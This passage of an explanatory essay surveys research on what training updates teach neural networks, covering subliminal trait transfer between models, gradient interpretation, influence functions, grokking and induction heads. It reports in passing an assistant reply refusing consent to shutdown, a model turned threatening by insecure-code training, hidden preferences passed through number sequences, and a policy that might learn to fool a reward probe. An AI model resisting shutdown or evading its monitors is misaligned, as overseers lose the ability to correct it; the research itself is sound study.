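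In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student, with Qwen's default system prompt, on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves. In one configuration, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with that system prompt and 13% with none, compared with 9% before training. Switching off the LoRA additions only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect for cats and eagles. The student had apparently tied the preference to the parts of the prompt that were present throughout training.

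Nief and colleagues also found that transfer was weak when the LoRA additions were very small or very large, and vanished when they trained all the weights. They concluded that it was an artefact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues likewise found transfer only with LoRA-style training, and only with an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. Both claims now look too strong. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites transfer with plain SGD and with Muon. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) obtained transfer in the small model Pythia-160M while training all the weights with plain SGD.

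Tang and colleagues also tested whether the teacher and student have to be the same model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had argued that they must share their initial weights, because otherwise they wouldn't link a preference to the same pattern of numbers. Tang and colleagues used two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo, whose versions differed in initial weights, training data or both. In the table, "different data" means the same text in a different order for Pythia, and different text for OLMo. The table gives the share of students that favoured the target animal more than every control student did, and the median gain in the animal's probability among those students.

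| Teacher and student | Pythia: share of students | Pythia: median gain (points) | OLMo: share of students | OLMo: median gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same initial weights, different data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different initial weights, same data | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

So the preference can pass between different models, but much more weakly. This is consistent with the one-step theorem, which gives a condition under which transfer must occur but doesn't rule it out otherwise. The starting point in the theorem is the model just before the teacher acquires its trait, not the random weights from which the model's original training began. Two models that began with the same random weights but were trained on different data already have different weights by then.

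Some of the signal may also be less hidden than it seems. Tang and colleagues made artificial sequences that copied how often the teacher used each number but nothing else about its answers. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the same-model transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier teams had found that shuffling the numbers largely destroyed the effect in bigger models trained to follow instructions. How much the preference depends on the numbers' frequencies and how much on their order may vary between models.

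A student must also have learned enough to acquire the trait. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues trained students to match a teacher's probabilities for each next word. Teachers taken from step 2,000 of Pythia's original training passed on a preference for bears to students from much later in that training. When later models taught step-2,000 students, the students acquired almost none of the preference, even though their teachers had a stronger one.

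### What takes the place of a reason

A farmer who wants to count a herd has a reason to prefer the lesson about cows to the lesson about grass. In these experiments, however, the lesson a model learned depended on which features it already had, how strongly it represented them, the context in which it trained and its starting weights. A trainer can change any of these without changing which lesson is right. For example, recording one input in larger units reversed which of two inputs the model relied on more, although the units had no bearing on which was more reliable.

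The trainer's reason can affect the outcome, but only if the trainer acts on it. The people who scattered the coins in CoinRun wanted an agent that collects coins, so they built levels in which running to the end no longer earned the reward. Because the two goals now earned different rewards, the same kind of training produced an agent that went for the coin.

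## Can we read what an update teaches, and choose among its lessons?

The people who scattered the coins in CoinRun had guessed which wrong lesson the agent might learn, but few would have guessed that training on insecure code could lead a language model to threaten people. A trainer who could read an update before applying it would depend less on such guesses. The current weights and the gradient fully determine what a plain SGD update does, but the gradient is an unlabelled list of up to billions of slopes. Researchers have tried to translate it into words, features and training examples.

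### Reading a gradient as words

A language model's last step is to score the possible next tokens by comparing its activations with every token's embedding. The logit lens applies this step to activations from lower layers to show which tokens they favour. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) applied the same technique to gradients.

The slopes for one layer are the outer product of its activations and error signals, and a prompt with n tokens gives a sum of n such products:

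gradient = Σ xᵢ · δᵢ,

where xᵢ is the list of activations entering the layer at token i, and δᵢ is the list of error signals there. A grid of millions of slopes therefore reduces to n pairs of lists, few enough for a person to go through if the prompt is short.

Katz and colleagues computed the gradient that would make GPT-2 complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris". The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is p − 1 for the target and p for any other token, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.01 and "Hawaii" 0.3, the slopes are −0.99 and +0.3. The backward pass therefore starts with −0.99 times the embedding of "Paris", plus 0.3 times the embedding of "Hawaii", plus smaller multiples of other tokens' embeddings. Moving against this signal pushes the output towards "Paris". Residual connections carry the signal back through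 the network, and the researchers could read "Paris" in the gradients of most layers, along with related words such as "Macron".

They also worked out what the update does in a feed-forward block, which has two weight matrices. In the first, it adds or subtracts copies of the block's input activations, which changes how strongly the block's units respond to similar activations later. In the second, it moves the units' output towards the target's embedding. They call this "imprint and shift". When the prompt was "Lionel Messi plays for" and the target was "Paris", the imprinted activations translated as "team". This helps identify the property the update relied on, and suggests that the update might also affect prompts about other players.

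To test their account, they edited GPT2-xl without a backward pass by adding the product of the last token's activations and the target's embedding to one matrix. Over 1,000 edits, this changed the answer to the given prompt about as reliably as the leading editing methods did. It was worse than ROME, one of those methods, at carrying the new answer over to paraphrases and at leaving other facts unchanged.

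The words are harder to interpret in the early layers, and the analysis covers only feed-forward layers, single prompts and plain SGD. A training batch can contain many thousands of tokens, which makes the list of vectors long. Also, much of what we can read from the error signals is the target word, which the trainer already knew.

### Splitting an update into features

Goodfire used labelled features instead. Its tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the activations, and an automated system gives it a label. For a feature with direction d, the calculation is

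score = average over tokens of a · (d · g),

where a is how active the feature is at a token and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations there. Suppose a text has two tokens. A pirate-speech feature has activations of 2 and 3, and the slopes along its direction are −0.1 and −0.2. Its score is the average of −0.2 and −0.6, or −0.4. A negative score means that strengthening the feature would lower the loss.

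Goodfire's example was a text in which the model did simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts teaches a model to be better at mathematics and to always talk like a pirate. The scores showed both lessons, along with smaller, largely unrelated ones, such as using encouraging language and transitional phrases beginning with "So".

The scores measure how the loss would respond if a feature were stronger, which isn't quite the same as how much the weight update will strengthen it. A feature that is inactive throughout the text scores zero, even if switching it on would lower the loss. The result also depends on the dictionary and its labels. Goodfire describes the method as "somewhat hacky" and says that better ways of interpreting gradients are needed.

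Newer methods look for patterns in the weight gradients. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) computes a gradient for each training document, scales the gradients to the same length, and looks for a set of directions, or "atoms", that can be added together a few at a time to produce each document's gradient. Researchers don't have to choose which behaviours to look for beforehand. To check that an atom corresponds to something real, the method measures how closely the full gradients of the documents associated with it point in the same direction.

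In *The GRADIEND Python Package*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) choose a feature and compare gradients for factual and altered versions of a text. A small network learns to compress a gradient into one number and expand that number into a change to the weights. Researchers can apply the change to test this interpretation of the gradient. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026) uses the method on German articles, but had to modify it because the model was often so sure of the right article that the gradient for it was nearly zero. A gradient reflects what the model can still learn from an example, so it shows little of what the model has already learned.

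### Tracing behaviour back to examples

We can also describe an update by its effect on other examples. The toy cow scorer's first update came from a half-hidden cow in a meadow, with slopes of −0.35 for outline and −0.70 for grass. For an empty meadow labelled "no cow", the slopes are 0 and +0.2. Multiplying the matching slopes and adding the products gives −0.14. With a step size of 0.1, the predicted rise in loss on the empty meadow is therefore 0.014, and the actual rise is 0.016. For a cow on a beach, the same calculation predicts a fall of 0.028, and the actual fall is 0.027.

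Influence functions extend this from one step to the whole of training. They estimate how the loss on a query q would change if someone removed a training example z and trained the model again. The score is

influence = ∇L(q) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss on one example and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of curvatures of the average training loss. At a minimum, the training examples' gradients cancel out. Removing one of N examples upsets the balance, and the weights move by about H⁻¹ · ∇L(z) / N before it returns. Multiplying that movement by the query's slopes gives the predicted change in its loss.

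Suppose a model has one weight, which it uses as its guess for every number. Its training set is ten numbers that average 3, one of which is 12, and the loss is half the squared error. Training sets the weight to 3. The curvature is 1 and the slope for the 12 is 3 − 12 = −9, so the formula predicts that removing the 12 would lower the weight by 0.9. Retraining would lower it by 1. For a query whose right answer is 4, the slope is −1 and the predicted rise in loss is 0.9. The actual rise is 1.5, because the loss curves upwards.

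The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers approximate it. The crudest method replaces H with the identity matrix, which leaves the simple product of gradients used for the cow scorer. TrackStar estimates the curvature from how compressed gradients vary together. K-FAC treats the layers as independent of each other, and the activations entering a layer as independent of its error signals. Like Shampoo, it then needs only two small matrices per layer. In K-FAC, one is for the activations and the other is for the error signals. EK-FAC corrects K-FAC's estimate by measuring how large the gradients are along each of its main directions.

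Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC to estimate influence in models with up to 52 billion weights. One query was a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, they included a scene from a novel in which the spaceship computer Hal seems lonely as his crew prepare to leave. Influence was spread over many sequences, which suggests that typical behaviour doesn't come from memorising a handful of them. Influence fell almost to zero when the key phrases appeared in the opposite order.

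The formula assumes that training ended at a unique minimum, which is rarely true of neural networks, so Grosse and colleagues didn't claim to predict what retraining would do. In practice, the scores approximate how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it to fit one example better while keeping its other outputs and its weights close to what they were. The team expected the scores to miss important events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

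### Do the scores find the right examples?

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked influence scores by retraining. They removed from a training set every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun that refers back to the subject. They trained one model on the full set and one on the filtered set, then kept only the test questions that the first got right and the second got wrong, because the removed sentences clearly mattered for these. They then ranked the training sentences by how much more they influenced the right version, such as "The boy hurt himself", than the wrong one, "The boy hurt herself".

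The share of the ten top-ranked sentences that had the property varied widely. It reached 86% for phrases like "there are few cars", 51% for two other kinds of grammar, and only 30% for reflexives, although a simple keyword search found reflexives perfectly. For facts such as the capital of Poland, it was 35% in one training set and 26% in another.

Many of the other high-ranking sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model to learn "the boy hurt himself". In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned just one of its two entities and only 19% mentioned both. Removing the sentences that seemed to support the facts lowered accuracy from 20.5% by only about 3 points, so the facts may not have depended on a clearly defined set of examples. The models were small, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, with one random seed per training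 set size.

A more common test is to retrain a model on many random subsets of the data. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 subsets, each with half the data, and measures how well the scores predict which subsets give a higher loss on a query. But retraining on the same subset with a different random start or data order also changes the loss. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that the attribution methods also add random error.

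*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes predicting how the data affect the whole range of models that training might produce. *MAGIC* (2025) notes that standard methods predict the average behaviour of newly trained models, and proposes fixing the random choices in training so that attribution can apply to one particular model. Explaining why a specific network learned about grass requires this second kind of attribution.

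The scores also depend on the query. *Concept Influence* (2026) replaces the query's loss with the activation of a chosen concept, such as flattery, so the scores measure influence on the trait instead of on one particular wording. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) searches for training passages that resemble the output in meaning, and calls the result a proxy for influence because it doesn't attempt the causal calculation.

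### Why deleting a lesson from the gradient fails

A trainer who can find the direction for pirate speech can subtract it from every update, but Goodfire says this eventually fails because the model learns another way to express the same thing.

Suppose the strength of a model's pirate accent is a + 0.2b, where a and b are two weights that start at zero, and a strength of 1 fits the training text best. Ordinary gradient descent mostly raises a. If the trainer removes the gradient for a from every update, a stays at zero, but b still has a small gradient and grows until it reaches 5, which makes the accent as strong as before. Learning takes about 26 times as many steps, but the loss is still lowest at a strength of 1. A real model has many more weights that could compensate as b does here.

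Other methods change the conditions under which the gradient is computed. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted concept's direction from the model's activations during fine-tuning and restores it afterwards, so the model has to fit the data without using that concept. On the insecure-code data, this reduced misaligned answers by a factor of ten without harming performance on the training task. It could work there because the model could also fit the data by learning a narrower lesson about code. The method would be much less promising for the pirate texts, since a model can't fit them without learning to write like a pirate.

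Preventative steering does the opposite and adds the unwanted trait during training. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) first find the average difference between a model's activations when it shows a trait, such as flattery, and when it doesn't. They add this vector to the activations during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards. As with inoculation prompting, training shifts the weights less toward the trait because something else, here the vector, already supplies it. The models picked up less of the trait, and they kept more of their general ability than when the team subtracted the vector after training.

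In gradient routing, the trainer decides which weights each example may change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on stories and sent the gradients from some of them, those about forests, to a reserved set of units. Deleting these units removed much of the model's ability to predict such stories. The units also absorbed some related learning from unlabelled examples. This helps when labels are incomplete, but it could also put useful abilities in the units the trainer means to delete.

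All three methods need the trainer to name the unwanted lesson in advance. Goodfire hopes to let the trainer see what each example would teach before choosing which of its lessons to keep. Its essay says existing algorithms could keep the arithmetic and drop the pirate speech, but reports no test of one on this example.

### Choosing the data from the inside

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, leave the update rule alone and use measurements of a model's internals to choose the training data. They measure how a slight increase in the weight given to each kind of data would change certain internal properties of the model. If χ is the matrix of these responses, dh the change in the data and dμ the change in the properties, then

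dμ = χ · dh.

To get a desired internal change, they run the equation backwards with the pseudo-inverse, χ†, which gives the smallest suitable change in the data:

dh = χ† · dμ.

They tested this on an induction circuit, a set of connected units that lets a language model continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. In a model with 3 million weights, they identified the tokens most closely tied to the circuit and changed how much these counted in the loss. The circuit hardly formed when these tokens were left out of the loss. When they counted four times as much as usual, it formed sooner, and the models often had three of the attention units that do the copying instead of the usual one.

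Their other experiment involved a choice between two lessons. Networks learned to tell correctly nested brackets, such as (()), from incorrect strings. The training data left out strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. So a network could succeed either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets.

Wang and Murfet relied on a theory that training favours whichever solution has the lower local learning coefficient, which is low when many weights can change without much effect on the loss. The theory applies to Bayesian learning, and they acknowledge that its extension to SGD is a hypothesis. They looked for training strings that would raise the coefficient for one rule more than for the other, generated more strings like them and trained 100 networks on each version of the data.

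| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31% |
| Extra strings meant to make nesting harder | 0.4% |
| Extra strings meant to make counting harder | 50% |

A network that checks nesting gets the omitted strings right, and one that counts gets them wrong. All 100 networks learned to count with the first set of extra strings, but more of them learned to check nesting with the second. Both rules classify every added string the same way, so the labels gave no direct evidence for either rule.

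Wang and Murfet got the lesson they wanted from the second set, but not for the reason they expected. They had designed it to raise the measure for counting. Instead, it lowered the measure for both rules, and by far more for nesting. They discovered this only because they measured the internal effect as well as the result. They suggest that their equation, which holds for very small changes, may break down for changes of this size.

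### Rewards read from the model itself

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) use a model's internal features to score its answers. They wanted Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims, or hallucinations. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web and labelled claims as supported or not. The team used these labels to train probes, small classifiers that read Gemma's activations. When one probe flagged a claim as probably false, Gemma had to keep, withdraw or correct it. Other probes estimated how well Gemma had done this, and their estimates were the main part of the reward for reinforcement learning.

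The model could learn to fool the probe. If the trainer backpropagates through a probe on the model being trained, the gradient may change the activations the probe reads without changing the model's behaviour. Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could affect its reward only through the words it wrote.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of this didn't come from changed weights:

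- The trained model hallucinated 10% less without any help.
- Another 35 points came from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing, which made it more careful in the rest of the answer.
- The remaining 13 points came from the corrections themselves, each chosen from 32 attempts.

With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model's reduction was about 31%. The monitor caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model still handled 42% of those badly.

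Side effects were small on most measures. The trained model made about 63 checkable claims per answer, as before, so it hadn't simply learned to say less. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, while most other scores barely moved. In rare cases, repeated corrections made an answer break down. The reward probes still worked on the trained model's activations, which is evidence that it hadn't learned to evade them. Prasad and colleagues caution that this might change with more training.

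Computing rewards with the probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 steps, and the team estimates that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,000.

These results need an independent check. The whole team works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability and has deployed probes for Rakuten that detect personal information. Gemini also both labelled the data for the probes and graded the final results, although the team audited samples by hand.

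Even if the results hold up, the probe doesn't choose which weights change. As with an answer key, it only supplies a score.

### Changes that come with a stated reason

Some methods do produce a reason for every change, but they change text. GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in 2025, improves the prompts of a system built on language models. The system tries a few tasks, and a language model reads the record of its attempts, including any error messages. It writes a diagnosis, for example that a second web search repeated the first instead of looking for the missing fact, and rewrites the prompt to prevent this. GEPA tests the new prompt and keeps it as a candidate if it scores better on those tasks. It also keeps prompts that are best on only some of the tasks, so later versions can combine their lessons.

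On the four tasks in the original paper, GEPA outscored GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier, by 10% on average and by up to 20%. It also needed up to 35 times fewer attempts. A written diagnosis can contain far more information about a failure than a score of 0 or 1, which probably explains much of this reduction. But GEPA doesn't change the model's weights, so it can only draw on abilities the model already has, and the new behaviour disappears when the prompt is removed.

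Anyone can read GEPA's reasons, but they may not explain why a change helped. The language model proposes a new prompt based on the diagnosis, but GEPA decides whether to keep it based on its score, so it can keep a useful prompt that came from a wrong diagnosis. This is a real possibility, because even a meaningless prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mathematics score. To find out whether the stated reason explains the improvement, someone would have to check that the new prompt fixes the failures named in the diagnosis, and that an equally long prompt about something irrelevant doesn't do as well.

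## How do organised circuits arise from steps that plan nothing?

GEPA's language model can plan several changes to a prompt that work only in combination. Gradient descent can't, because it moves each weight according to the slope of the loss for that weight, measured at the current weights. Yet trained networks contain circuits whose parts are of little or no use alone. Researchers have followed two of these circuits closely enough to explain how they form. One adds numbers, and the other, the induction circuit, continues repeated phrases.

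### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, using all of them at every step. It soon got every training sum right while failing on the others. Its accuracy on unseen sums climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 steps, and it did so quite suddenly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

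Nanda and colleagues worked out the finished network's algorithm from its weights. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, called the frequency. The network stores the angle as a cosine and a sine, and its later layers combine the two numbers using a school identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb).

A similar identity gives the sine. The network now has the angle of the sum, and multiples of 113 have no effect because they only add full turns of the circle. It then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.

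A single frequency barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from two wrong answers, which score 0.998. This network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and each gives nearly the top score to different wrong answers. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. The formula explains 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from those scores raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Networks trained from four other random starts used the same algorithm, with three or four frequencies each. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce different circuits, and that simple networks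 without attention use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers.

### Progress before the test score moved

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they looked for them in saved versions of the network using two measures. The restricted loss measures error with only those frequencies kept in the output, so it falls as the trigonometric circuit improves. The excluded loss measures error on the training sums with those frequencies removed, so it rises when the network stops relying on memory.

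| Steps | Phase | Loss on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The circuit was therefore growing for thousands of steps before test accuracy rose, much as Barak and colleagues found for parity. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised answers, which masked the general algorithm's effect on accuracy until the algorithm was strong enough to overcome it.

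These measures depend on hindsight, because the team took the key frequencies from the finished network. The team also says it cannot predict when the sudden improvement will come.

### Why the cheaper circuit wins

During circuit formation the loss on the training sums stayed flat, so it can't have been the main thing driving the change. The sum of the squared weights was falling, however, which points to weight decay, AdamW's slight shrinking of every weight at each step. This has roughly the same effect as adding a penalty to the loss:

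total = loss + (α/2) · (sum of squared weights),

where α sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the score for the right answer is m + 3g, where m is the strength of a memorising circuit and g that of a general one, and a score of 10 fits the training data. Memorisation comes first, so training reaches m = 10 and g = 0. Weight decay then shrinks m a little, and the score falls below 10. Gradient steps on the loss raise the score again, and they increase g three times as much as m because g has three times the effect on the score. Over many steps, g gains 1 for every 3 that m loses, until m is 1 and g is 3. The score stays close to 10, while the sum of the squared weights falls from 100 to 10.

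Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) built a theory on this idea in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores from small weights. A memorising circuit needs larger weights as the training set grows because it has more to store, whereas a general circuit can handle new examples with the same weights. Below some critical number of examples, memorising should be more efficient. They tested the premise by training some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on enough data to generalise. To produce the same scores, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the data grew, while the general ones didn't.

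The theory also predicted a previously unreported effect, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. If a network that has already generalised continues training on a small enough subset of its data, it should go back to memorising. When they tested this, accuracy on unseen sums fell from 100% to nearly zero, with a sharp threshold in the size of the subset. In another experiment they trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, near the critical size, and at least six settled at middling accuracy, apparently with both circuits active.

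In ungrokking, a network that has already learned the true rule loses it when a lookup table can fit the training data with smaller weights. This makes it hard to say that weight decay favours the true rule.

It is less clear how far weight decay explains grokking in general. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on addition without any regularisation never generalised. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights couldn't. But others have seen grokking without weight decay, and Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent has an implicit bias that works in the same direction as weight decay.

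The two teams' results are also in some tension. Varma and colleagues predicted that the strength of weight decay wouldn't affect the critical size, and it didn't in their ungrokking runs. But when Nanda and colleagues used a smaller modulus, 53, the network generalised only after they made weight decay five times stronger. Weaker decay might also have worked in a longer run.

### Two heads that need each other

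The second case needs no penalty, but its parts depend on each other more obviously. If a text mentions "Marta Kovač" and later has "Marta" again, a language model should predict "Kovač" next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit that does this with two attention heads, which are units that give each token a weighted mixture of information from earlier tokens.

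A previous-token head in a lower layer records at each position which token came before it, so the position of "Kovač" in "Marta Kovač" also contains "preceded by Marta". An induction head in a higher layer attends to a position whose record matches the current token, then copies the token at that position to the output. When "Marta" appears again, it matches the record at "Kovač", so the model predicts "Kovač". This mechanism also works for names that were not in the training data.

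Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed early and within a short period, visible as a bump in the loss curve. Over the same period, the models became much better at in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. When the team changed the design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement came at that time too. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of the ability. For large models, the evidence that these heads are responsible for most in-context learning is only correlational. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, makes the narrower claim that the two kinds of head are sufficient for this copying behaviour in a small two-layer model.

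### How a part earns credit before its partner exists

In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues ask why gradient descent should ever find this circuit. If neither head exists, strengthening one of them seems to achieve nothing. They consider three answers:

- The weights could wander until they happened on a half-formed version.
- Each part could first have been useful for something else, as a light-sensitive membrane was before there was a lens to go with it.
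- The random starting weights could already contain faint versions of many circuits, of which training strengthens the useful ones. Researchers call these lottery tickets.

They favour lottery tickets but suspect that all three play some part. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also uses a lottery-ticket mechanism to explain how particular frequencies emerge in two-layer networks that learn modular addition.

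Nanda and colleagues doubted that usefulness for something else fully explains how the circuit forms, because it also forms on random tokens with one repeated stretch. In that data, the previous token gives no information about the next one, so a previous-token head can't lower the loss by itself. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) found that the copying step inside the induction head can lower the loss by itself.

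"Birth of a Transformer: A Memory Viewpoint" (Bietti et al., 2023) describes training a simplified two-layer transformer on strings of characters with the statistics of Shakespeare's text. Within a string, each trigger character was always followed by the same character, but that character changed from one string to the next. In one experiment, some of the weight matrices were frozen for the first 300 steps. The matrices that direct attention learned nothing until the output matrix had learned to copy. The output matrix could learn on its own, even while attention was still spread evenly over the text.

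Suppose the vocabulary has 100 tokens and the context contains ten different ones, including the right answer. A model that guesses evenly from the whole vocabulary gives the right answer a probability of 0.01, so its loss is 4.6. A model that attends evenly to the ten tokens in the context and copies them gives it a probability of 0.1, so its loss is 2.3. Copying therefore receives credit for lowering the loss even before either head can find the right token to copy.

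Once copying works, attending more to the right token lowers the loss. The previous-token head still doesn't exist, but the lower head already gives every token a faint mixture of everything before it, including its immediate predecessor. Matching against this trace of the predecessor is slightly better than chance, so the gradient strengthens the matching weights too. A clearer trace would now lower the loss further, so the gradient also pushes the lower head to concentrate on the previous token.

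Bietti and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version with unlimited data, one gradient step on each of the three matrices in this order is enough to produce the circuit. They kept many parts of the network fixed at random starting values, so the order may be less clear in an ordinary language model.

### Why the loss then drops abruptly

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) observed the copying stage as a plateau. They gave a two-layer transformer two handwritten characters, each with one of five labels, then repeated one of the characters, and the model had to give its label. The labels changed from one sequence to the next, so memorising them didn't help. For a long time accuracy stayed at 50%, above the 20% expected from guessing among all five labels, because the model had learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence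 but couldn't match a character to its label. Then the loss fell quickly and accuracy reached 99.99%.

A product of three numbers behaves similarly. Let the loss be ½(1 − abc)², where a, b and c stand for the strengths of three parts. The slope for a is

−(1 − abc) · bc,

so how much credit a receives depends on the other two. If all three start at 0.1, each slope is about −0.01. With a step size of 0.1, they take about 83 steps to reach 0.5, and over that time the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.38. Another 14 steps take them to 0.9 and the loss to 0.04. No part of the rule changes along the way. Each part simply makes the others more worth improving. If b and c had been 1 from the start, a would have closed a tenth of its remaining gap at every step, with no plateau. If all three had been exactly zero, none would ever have moved.

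Singh and colleagues looked for parts of this kind by "clamping" some of the network's computations, holding them at their correct values throughout training so that the network had to learn only the rest. When it had only copying left to learn, the loss fell smoothly. When it had only matching left to learn, including the previous-token head, the loss still plateaued briefly and then dropped quickly. This pattern largely disappeared once they supplied the previous-token head as well. They conclude that the previous-token head, the matching and the copying interact. Using more kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while using more labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the sudden drop.

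Clamping is stronger evidence than watching parts appear in order, because it intervenes in the learning itself. But the task is far simpler than language, and the finished network is more redundant than the two-head diagram suggests. It had eight heads in its upper layer, and several became induction heads. Any one of them could learn the task alone, but more slowly. The one that learned fastest alone was also the first to emerge, and the strongest, when all eight trained together.

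In both circuits, a path of small improvements led from the starting weights to the finished mechanism. Copying lowered the loss by itself, and matching lowered it with the help of a crude substitute for the component it works with. While the loss was flat, the trigonometric circuit grew because it let the other weights shrink. Where no such path exists, as with parity over a large secret subset, gradient descent does not find the mechanism in any reasonable time, however simple the mechanism is.

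### Counting the free directions

Finding these circuits took a lot of manual work, and each measure based on them applies to only one task. The local learning coefficient, which Wang and Murfet used to choose training data, can be calculated without knowing the circuit. It comes from singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, and reflects how many nearby settings of the weights perform almost as well.

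The weight settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of that solution's loss form a region. As ε shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. For one weight with a loss of w², making ε a hundred times smaller makes the region ten times narrower, so λ is ½. With a loss of w⁴, which is flatter near zero, the region becomes only about three times narrower, and λ is ¼. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. A model with d weights has a coefficient of d/2 if the data determine them all, and less if the data leave some directions free. A low coefficient therefore means a simple solution, even in a network with billions of weights.

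The theory says how a learner should trade simplicity against accuracy. With n training examples, the preferred solution is approximately the one with the lowest

n · loss + λ · log n.

Suppose a crude solution has a loss of 0.01 and a coefficient of 10, and an exact one has a loss of 0 and a coefficient of 50. Each solution's total is the number of examples times its loss, plus its coefficient times the natural log of the number of examples, and the lower total is favoured. With 1,000 examples the totals are 79 and 345, which favour the crude solution. With 100,000 they are 1,115 and 576, which favour the exact one. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) describes this formula as the basis of one approach to understanding how networks develop. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the theory to grokking. This idea of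 efficiency differs from Varma and colleagues', since a solution can have small weights and still have few free directions.

The research organisation Timaeus and others use the coefficient to follow training, which is called developmental interpretability. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the estimated coefficient jumps when new structure forms inside the network. So far the work has used relatively small networks and its validation is preliminary, though related estimates have identified tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion weights.

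The theory may not fully apply to SGD, because it describes Bayesian learning, which weighs all possible settings of the weights against the data, whereas SGD follows a single path. The definition also assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, but partway through training they usually aren't.

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a large model, so researchers estimate the coefficient by moving the weights about at random near the solution and seeing how far the loss rises. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the estimate as

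λ ≈ nβ · (average loss nearby − loss at the solution),

where β controls how strongly the loss restricts the random movement. Another setting, γ, pulls the weights back towards the solution. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that the region explored has to be large enough to capture the valley but small enough to leave out its neighbours. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) likewise notes that one has to choose a scale.

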